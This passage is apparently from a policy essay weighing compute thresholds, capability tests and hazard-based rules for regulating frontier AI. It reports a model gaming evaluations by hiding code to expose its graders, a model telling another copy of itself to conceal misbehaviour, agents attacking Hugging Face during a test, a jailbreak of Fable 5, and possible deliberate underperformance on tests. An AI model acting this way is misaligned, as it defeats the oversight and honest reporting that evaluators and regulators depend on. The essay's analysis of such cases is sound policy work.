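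The cost of testing matters much less for large models than for small ones. Tamindir gives average costs of $16 to $54 per task on GDPx for the three leading models. If each of METR's 1,000 runs cost $50, the total would be $50,000. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler used, that is 0.07 per cent of the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but about 70 per cent of the cost of a run of 10^23. The 70 per cent figure is too high, because small models are cheaper to run. Even so, the difference explains why Transformer's defence of compute thresholds presents them as a relief for start-ups, since those with small models would avoid the tests altogether.

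Governments would also need people to run or check the tests. The US centre that assesses new models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). By November 2026 the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### Measurements at the frontier in 2026

Tests are least precise for the most capable models, which matter most for novelty. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

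The formula above shows why such a ceiling arises. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people eight hours, and s is 1. A model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed on 80 per cent of those tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon on 89 per cent. If the suite has only ten such tasks, doubling the horizon would add about one success.

Estimates were already very uncertain below the ceiling. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but METR still warned against giving weight to whether a new model was just below the frontier or 20 per cent above it. In March, METR reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to analytical choices. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up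 to 20 per cent.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not settle on a number at all. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some attempts it hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests that would decide its score, and on another task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated attempts that involved cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
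|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard method puts GPT-5.6 Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. If cheating counts as success, it is far ahead of both. METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement is sensible, but it would be hard to defend as the basis of a legal duty. If a law covered every model with a horizon above 24 hours, the company and the regulator could cite different rows of the table to dispute whether the law applied.

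Training compute is much easier to measure than capability. EU regulators accept a developer's estimate of compute if it is accurate to within 30 per cent, whereas the upper end of METR's narrowest interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is eight times the lower end. Precision is of little use if compute is the wrong thing to measure, but a company can at least know in advance whether the law will cover its model.

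METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the 16-hour limit on its tests may not last. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". People need more time to attempt the longer tasks for comparison, and a simple program can't score the open-ended ones.

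### A legal trigger based on hacking skill

The US government has already tried using capability tests instead of compute. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains no compute threshold. Section 3 tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

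The order directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model under development qualifies. Developers could also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

In practice, the arrangement has been less voluntary than the text suggests. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The think tank, a critic of the administration, calls the result de facto licensing.

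Hacking is an anticipated risk, and a direct test of hacking skill measures it far more directly than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP does. Such a test could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and exempt a very large model that isn't. Developers also couldn't avoid it by moving computation from training to inference, provided the testers allowed the model enough inference.

The same feature makes it a poor test of novelty. A model with a new ability to manipulate people, or to help with a biological weapon, would not be a covered frontier model unless it also hacked well. The order's history also suggests this problem, since the Center for American Progress traces it to Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos' hacking ability. The government finished the framework by early August, so the trigger came about four months after the model that prompted it. Better preparation could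 have prevented this delay, because Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing models for hacking since 2023, but nobody could have prepared a test for a danger that had not been described.

The government also seems to choose which models to test before it runs the classified test. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a Politico report that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests choosing models with a public screen, based on compute or capability, and keeping the detailed tests secret. She compares this to export controls, for which the government has long published simple limits such as processor speed so that companies know whether they are covered.

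Companies currently can't easily tell whether their models are covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the government had still not released the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. Publishing a hacking test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But under secrecy, developers without a security clearance may not know the threshold for their own models, as Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes independent research centres as assessors.

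### Capability thresholds and mixed triggers

AI companies set their own capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for a model's ability to improve AI, and METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it.

Anthropic's equivalent, a threshold concerning a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, shows how hard such a level can be to apply. In September 2026, METR used five tasks and ten business days of access to examine whether Claude Opus 5.5 would have this effect at Anthropic. It described the work as preliminary and not meant to verify compliance with any threshold. Other METR staff spent months investigating inside the company and concluded that AI was speeding up its research roughly twofold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya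 Cotra of METR, who read their report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If she is right, people with deep access could establish that the threshold had been crossed, but a short series of tests was not enough to do so.

Heim and Koessler prefer capability thresholds for choosing safeguards, but such thresholds work less well as the first filter, because every developer would have to test its models to find out whether testing was required.

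A mixed trigger is meant to combine the benefits of compute thresholds and capability tests. Transformer describes drafts of California's SB 1047 that would have covered models above a compute threshold, models that cost more than a set amount to train, and models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. It calls the last clause "a bit of a fudge", but argues that a fast-moving industry sometimes needs that kind of fudge.

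A clause covering any model "similar to a model above the threshold" would have included GPT-5, which probably fell below the American compute threshold. It would also include low-cost imitations of models that people had already studied for a year, and the novelty argument gives little reason to examine those imitations. To limit the clause to new abilities, legislators would have to change the wording to something like "more capable than any model already examined".

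Either version needs a method of comparison, and neither applies until the developer has something to test. Under a mixed trigger, compute would create the duties that begin before or during training, and capability tests would add models that turned out better than their size suggested. LawAI, a legal research institute, supports roughly this approach in its comments to California's policy working group. It calls compute an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a promising complement, and recommends combining several definitions with exemptions.

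### Marking novelty with a general benchmark

A general benchmark could mark novelty without naming any danger. Regulators would run one cheap, broad test on each serious new model and examine any that clearly beat those already studied:

scrutinise the model if G > G₀ + m

Here G is the model's score, G₀ is the best score among well-studied models, and m is a margin for error. This is the novelty argument's compute rule with a measure of ability in place of training compute. It is better in some respects, because it would respond to new training methods, better data and long reasoning as well as to scale. It would also cover few models, since a rule covering each new leader on Epoch's index would apply to only about seven a year.

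The margin is hard to set. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by less than three points on Epoch's index, so a three-point margin would have excluded it. The rule would have covered GPT-5 if it required no margin, but then it would also cover models that took the lead by chance.

A score can also depend heavily on the test's set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it ran with software that rival developers could not use. It scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral software. A legislature could specify the neutral software, but a regulator assessing danger would be more interested in what the model can do with better support, which the higher score measures.

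A legal threshold would change developers' incentives too. *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Companies now want high scores for publicity, but if a high score brought legal duties, some would want a lower one. A company could easily make its model fail a few tasks, and it would be hard to prove that the failures were deliberate. Understating training compute would be harder to hide, because it means misreporting a large and expensive project that leaves records of chips and electricity.

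A more serious problem with a general score is that it is an average, so a model could gain one unprecedented ability with almost no effect on its total. Compute doesn't detect new abilities directly either. Both measures only indicate that a model is unusual in a way that has often gone with new abilities. The benchmark would still be useful as a second trigger near release, because it would catch models like GPT-5 that compute misses, but it can't replace compute for duties that begin during training.

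### Duties for a danger nobody has described

The hardest objection to the novelty argument accepts everything so far, including that compute selects the right models to test. If nobody can write a test for an unforeseen danger, a law that makes developers test for it requires nothing of them in practice. A developer could run every known evaluation, pass them all and learn nothing about the danger the law was meant to address.

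This is a good objection to any duty to show that a model is free of unknown dangers. It is weaker against duties that help people notice or respond to a problem, so it matters what each duty could reveal.

Notification lets a regulator know that an unusually large model is coming and who is building it, though it doesn't by itself reveal any danger. If a similar model at another company later does something strange, the regulator will know whom to warn.

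Securing a model's parameters, or weights, keeps it possible to respond to dangers, though it doesn't uncover them either. The export controls of June 2026 made Anthropic shut down its frontier models for nineteen days, by De Mooy's count. Whether or not that was justified, it was possible because people used the models through services that Anthropic could switch off. Nobody could shut down a model once copies of its weights were on thousands of private computers.

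Open-ended red-teaming, in which experts probe a model without a fixed list of tasks, can reveal a new danger. The experts describe the danger, and other people can then write a test for it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives some idea of how this happens. METR set out to measure software skill, and found the cheating because it examined how the model had succeeded as well as how often. A scoring program alone would have counted those attempts as successes.

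Red-teamers' findings depend on their access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version alongside the finished one, and information about internal incidents. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Without naming a specific danger, a law could specify such access and protect testers' right to publish, but it could not guarantee that they would think of the right things to try.

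Staged release exposes a model to more people, who will try things that no tester did. GPT-5.6's limited preview began on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a broad launch. A limited preview can reveal common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. If a harmful behaviour occurred in one of every 100,000 sessions, a preview with 10,000 sessions would have about a 10 per cent chance of showing it at least once, while a million sessions would almost certainly show it.

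Monitoring has the best record so far. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models with revealing relevant incidents, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Monitoring can reveal a danger nobody has described, because people need only record enough of a model's behaviour and notice that something is wrong, without having predicted it. It fails if models learn to hide what they are doing. METR says ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, because that would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

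Recent American commitments allow for surprises of this kind. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI also agreed to announce, by the end of 2026, a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Both followed the attack on Hugging Face, so the general danger was already known. But a company can apply a rule about unexpected access without listing everything its agents might do, provided it has written down what it expects them to do.

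Incident reporting could carry this information to regulators and other developers, but current laws define incidents mainly by their harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident", and that the act defines this term for AI systems, the products built around a model, but not for the models themselves. California's list of catastrophic risks also covers only dangers that legislators could already describe. A reporting duty based on novelty would have to cover behaviour that surprised a developer even if it hurt nobody. Under such a rule, if OpenAI had noticed its supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages in July 2026, it would have had to report the exchange even if the agents had never attacked anyone.

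## The case for regulating only demonstrated hazards

Many critics of compute triggers think the law should impose duties only in response to demonstrated hazards, meaning dangers shown by an incident, an experiment or a test on an existing model. If they are right, a model's novelty gives a government no reason to impose even a modest duty on its developer.

The best-known statement of this view is *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), with which California's governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on "the system's actual risks", and insisted that any California law rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he also agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. SB 1047 would have made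 developers adopt safeguards and created a state board to oversee them, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. This suggests that he objected more to the duties than to the threshold, although he criticised both in the veto message.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have developed this position furthest. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose economic effects arrive slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise their work around it. They accept that criminals can misuse a model without waiting for these changes, but they would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict models. Their writings and Newsom's message contain five arguments against acting on undemonstrated dangers.

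### Calibrating a rule without evidence

A legislator has to decide how strict a duty should be, which means estimating what it would prevent. In its simplest form the test is:

impose the duty if p × r × H > c

Here p is the chance of the harm without the duty, r is the share of that risk the duty removes, H is the cost of the harm, and c is the cost of the duty. Without evidence, the legislator can only guess p and r, and so can't tell a sensible rule from a wasteful one.

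*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, applies this point to the most extreme harm. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past events, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. A duty worth $480 million if the chance is 12 per cent would be worth $10 million if it is 0.25 per cent. The median estimate among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 per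 cent.

Forecasters' track records don't show who is right about rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet on a standard scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster was better.

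The estimate of r may be no better. Jotwell, a legal review, takes "AI as Normal Technology" to imply that safety laws passed this early would target the wrong problems. If so, complying with them would have costs but no benefit.

The usual reply is that waiting is also a decision made without evidence. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto, quotes its description of the dilemma. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities advance suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably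 increase existential risk, but that prediction has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject on those grounds.

Acting early and waiting are both gambles, so the dilemma doesn't show that acting early is better. The case for some early duties is that they produce the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) responds directly to Newsom's veto and to a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harms from advanced models. It argues that too high a standard of evidence makes governments systematically neglect some risks, and that regulators should first make those risks easier to identify and study.

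LawAI makes a related case for "optionality", which means building government capacity that would be useful in many possible futures. The argument assumes a real chance that within ten years AI will bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who doubt that, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, will find the argument much weaker, though a government might still want to know what the largest developers are building.

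I expect the calibration argument to succeed against burdensome duties but not against light ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard supports the same conclusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Requiring developers to tell a regulator about a very large training run plausibly meets that standard, but banning the model's release does not. Extinction is also the hardest risk to forecast. They think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, and many of the risks anticipated in current law depend on abilities that evaluators can partly measure.

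### A claim that no test can refute

Tests cover only known dangers, so a developer whose model passes them all still cannot satisfy a regulator worried about unforeseen ones. The regulator could use that worry to justify a reporting duty, a licence or a total ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should determine what a person does. They also think such restrictions lack legitimacy, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight Institute, they ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model, ban the release of open weights, or limit where researchers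 may travel. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that supporters who can't name a limit will demand more restrictions with each generation of models, and then extend those demands to the next powerful technology.

The essay gives two precedents. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

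This argument seriously weakens the stronger form of the novelty argument, because nobody can refute the claim that unknown dangers exist. Defenders can still make the case for a particular duty refutable by stating what findings would end it. For example, a statute could end scrutiny of a class of models if two years of open-ended study found no dangerous behaviour that earlier models lacked. The general claim about unknown dangers would remain unrefuted, but it would no longer be enough to keep that duty in force.

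A requirement to demonstrate harm before regulating can become hard to satisfy, because a company can always call for one more study. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies did this. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line of warning on each packet. The companies' own research had confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The oil industry had similar warnings. A report commissioned by its American trade association in 1968 described a 25 per cent rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 as realistic.

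Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same conduct. In both histories, companies had the evidence and played it down, so the main lesson is that governments should make companies disclose what they know. That lesson supports a compute trigger for disclosure requirements, but it gives much less support to restrictions based on dangers that nobody, including the company, has found.

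### The cost to useful and open models

Newsom complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting a model burdens its developer and lawful users, even though the person responsible for the harm is a criminal. Developers of open-weight models have the most to lose, because they can't monitor how people use a model or recall it once they have released it.

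Much of this criticism relies on the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024):

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk from the tools people already have

To use the framework, an analyst names a threat, assesses how serious it already is and how good the existing defences are, and then looks for evidence of the risk the model adds. A model that explains a poison no better than a search engine adds little. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers centre their decisions on this marginal risk, measured against earlier technologies such as search engines. The stronger form of the novelty argument includes no specific threat, so an analyst can't complete even the first step.

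The framework works well for deciding whether to restrict a model, but less well for deciding which models to examine, because a model's marginal risk is unknown until somebody examines it. A compute trigger used as a filter determines who does the examination, so it is compatible with the framework.

Marginal risk also depends heavily on the baseline. If a regulator compares each new model with the one released a few months earlier, every increase can look too small to matter, yet ten successive increases of 10 per cent multiply the original risk by about 2.6. A baseline fixed at an earlier date avoids this problem, but it also holds each developer responsible for risk that its competitors have already created.

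The duties now in force are fairly light for companies that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Transformer argues that the proposed substitutes, such as a model's number of users or its demonstrated impact, track capability less well and often can't be measured until after release. Open-weight developers need separate treatment for some duties. They can notify a regulator and test a model before publishing it, but they can't monitor private copies, and Bommasani and colleagues note that they may not know how people use their models. A law that assumed developers keep control of a model after release would in effect forbid open release.

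The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it relies on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They rank voluntary pre-release testing low on that scale because it can give defenders time to prepare. They also list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures both sides support. Most of the requirements in California, New York and Illinois are of this type, and all three legislatures passed them.

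### Harms that have already arrived

When officials work on dangers nobody has seen, they have less time to help people whom AI is already hurting. The International AI Safety Report, as Bommasani and colleagues summarise it, found clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased or false output, and violations of privacy. It found growing but still unclear evidence for hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large effects on employment. A regulator who set priorities by strength of evidence would start with the first group. Newsom also feared that a law about the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security" about everything else.

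Newsom's own record counts against this argument. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, he signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. The same legislature had passed those bills and SB 1047, so its work on future dangers had not prevented work on present ones. Finding skilled staff is harder than passing bills, and a small agency could easily spend all its time on a few frontier models. But regulating observed harms also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates that collecting and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger.

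Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of the argument, about defences. Protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few AI companies may need only an order from the executive branch, and voters may find it satisfying. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will choose the easier course and leave society unprepared when dangerous abilities become widely available.

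Politicians could plausibly be tempted in that way, but compute triggers can't explain much of the neglect of defences so far. The only federal trigger ended in January 2025, and more than a year later the Knight Institute essay still found the government's investment in defences underwhelming. Reports about coming models could even help the people who run those defences, if officials passed the reports on in time.

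### Regulating use instead of models

One argument against compute triggers is that the law should regulate how a model is used, because that is where the harm occurs. The same model can help a student with chemistry or a criminal with a poison. Bommasani and colleagues observe that asking whether a knife is safe is different from asking whether a knife on a playground is safe. Newsom similarly faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

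Biology illustrates the critics' case, because a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would work whether the attacker used a small model, a large one or a textbook.

But governments can usually regulate both a technology and its use. Lawfare cites aviation, where the US regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. Rules about use also do little to stop people who intend to break the law. And some dangers arise before a model has any outside users, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

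Use-based rules can also cover far more organizations than a compute trigger. A rule on AI in hiring applies to every employer that uses a covered tool, including small firms with simple software, while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers a handful of developers. It is therefore odd to prefer use-based rules because they are lighter. They may also be harder to enforce. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and as a result many reported nothing.

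The critics are right that a regulator concerned with bias in hiring or lending should look at how a model is used, since its size is a poor predictor of the harm. Their argument fails only when used to oppose all rules for developers.

### A laboratory trial in biology

Help with biological weapons is one of the anticipated risks that legislators mention most often. In 2025 the evidence for it came largely from written tests and companies' own assessments. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on one test. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

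A randomised trial of 153 novices, published in 2026, tested whether this kind of knowledge helps in a real laboratory. Some had help from mid-2025 AI models. On the main outcome, 5.2 per cent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

Critics may fairly infer that written tests overstated how much these models would help a beginner. Practical skill seems to have remained a serious obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of biological attacks would suggest. The best direct evidence would have counted against restricting models in 2025 on the ground that they already gave novices large practical help. Under the marginal-risk framework, this kind of result should count for more than a model's exam score.

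The result supports little more than that, because so few people succeeded. The percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so the data are compatible with AI having nearly doubled the success rate. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time.

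The trial also provides little evidence about people with training, whom a model might help more or less than it helps beginners. Companies had replaced the models it tested by the time the results appeared, and no comparable trial with models from 2026 seems to exist. Any rule that waits for demonstrated hazards faces this delay, because good laboratory evidence takes months to gather and is nearly always about an earlier generation of models.

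However, defenders of early triggers shouldn't treat the delay as evidence of danger. The trial is a reason to repeat the experiment with newer models and far more people, but not to assume that the next result would be different. A compute trigger could help select the models.

### Hacking after the incidents of 2026

The evidence is much stronger in cyber security, and both sides can cite it. Before 2026, a law about models that carry out sophisticated attacks would have addressed an anticipated risk. By autumn 2026, evaluators had watched models complete long simulated attacks, and OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company. LawAI discusses two other cases, the RubyGems incident in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, as examples of the risk that incidents go unreported.

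For someone who wants rules based on demonstrated hazards, these incidents provide enough evidence to start. A legislator can now require developers to isolate agents during hacking tests, log what the agents do and tell the victims of any attack. None of these duties needs a compute threshold, and the same evidence can help determine how strict each one should be.

The incidents provide little evidence that the compute triggers already in force work. The EU's and California's duties applied in July but did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI thinks the state laws may be poorly suited to such events. A defender can reply that these laws were new and that the EU had not yet gained its enforcement powers. This partly excuses the laws, but it doesn't show that they work.

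Preparing early for a hazard looks better than triggering regulation early. Britain's AI Security Institute had its hacking tests ready before anyone had demonstrated the hazard at this level, and it prepared them without a statute that selected models by compute.

The effect of a hazard-based law in July 2026 would have depended on how broadly it described the hazard. A law covering "models with advanced hacking skill" could have required secure containment, because testers had demonstrated that skill in April. A law limited to "isolated agents that contact one another and organise an attack", which nobody had yet demonstrated, would have required nothing. The broader wording is more useful, but it covers behaviour that nobody has seen, so it brings back some of the precaution that critics wanted to avoid.

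The history of the internet supports two lessons. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected computers within a day. Bommasani and colleagues stress that researchers already knew about the underlying weaknesses. Governments responded to individual incidents but left the design of the network alone until it had become very difficult to change. Bommasani and colleagues draw the lesson that policymakers should act while a technology is still taking shape.

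Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that companies later learned to patch software faster, test it automatically and pay outsiders to report flaws. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Governments managed this without restricting computers or the internet. They admit that the change was painful, that teenagers brought down major websites, and that government help with security might have reduced the damage. The two accounts agree that earlier work on defences would have been worthwhile, but differ over whether access to the technology needed limits.

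Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that limits on AI models would last. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, so a restriction delays access by only that long. This objection is nearly decisive if a government wants to keep hacking tools away from criminals permanently. But a few months may be most of what is needed for a duty to examine a new model and warn the people who maintain vulnerable software.

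### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models after their release. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive security. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

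The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Unnamed officials said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and could have avoided the order by engaging more. On this account, the episode is an example of hazard-based regulation working quickly, because the government stepped in after someone demonstrated a danger in an existing model and the company failed to deal with it.

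Anthropic disputes almost every part of that account. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

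This is a marginal-risk defence: Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was real but added almost nothing to what people could already do with other tools. If that is right, the government met a crude standard of demonstration, because somebody had shown the model doing something it was supposed to refuse, but it still had no good reason to withdraw the model. Both accounts come from interested parties, and the officials spoke to Fox Business anonymously. Anthropic's account is more specific, and outsiders could in principle check it by giving the same tasks to the models Anthropic names.

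The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, so some of the burden falls on ordinary users. Anthropic says researchers at the US centre that tests AI models agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

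Before launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. This weakens the argument, which people who favour early examination might make, that it would have settled the dispute before the public had the model. The two sides had not agreed which findings would justify which response. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, and high if the officials are right.

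## When novelty alone justifies a legal duty

The US government suspended Fable 5 because of a particular jailbreak. A law based on novelty would impose duties on a developer even if nobody had found anything wrong with its model. The fourth premise of the novelty argument is that limited duties are worth the burden in that situation. Whether this is true depends mainly on how burdensome a duty is and how likely it is to reveal a danger in time.

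### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers usually discuss this problem in terms of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible harms before scientists have established them. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) shows that people use the name for rules that contradict one another. The weak version is that uncertainty is no reason to do nothing. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, for example, governments should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible.

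The strong version of the precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof: anyone who wants to do something new must first show it is safe. A group of environmentalists adopted it in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration. An earlier European conference on the seas went further, declaring that even a small doubt about an activity's safety should stop it if the worst case is serious enough.

Sunstein, a law professor, accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one, which bars officials from taking any step that could cause serious harm. He objects that this forbids every option, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Long drug trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

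The same is true of a model with great hacking skill. If a regulator keeps it off the market until the developer proves it safe, software companies can't use it to find and repair flaws before criminals do. A supporter of strict rules could reply that the law should give priority to one of these risks. Sunstein answers that the strong version looks workable because people notice the risks on one side and overlook the rest.

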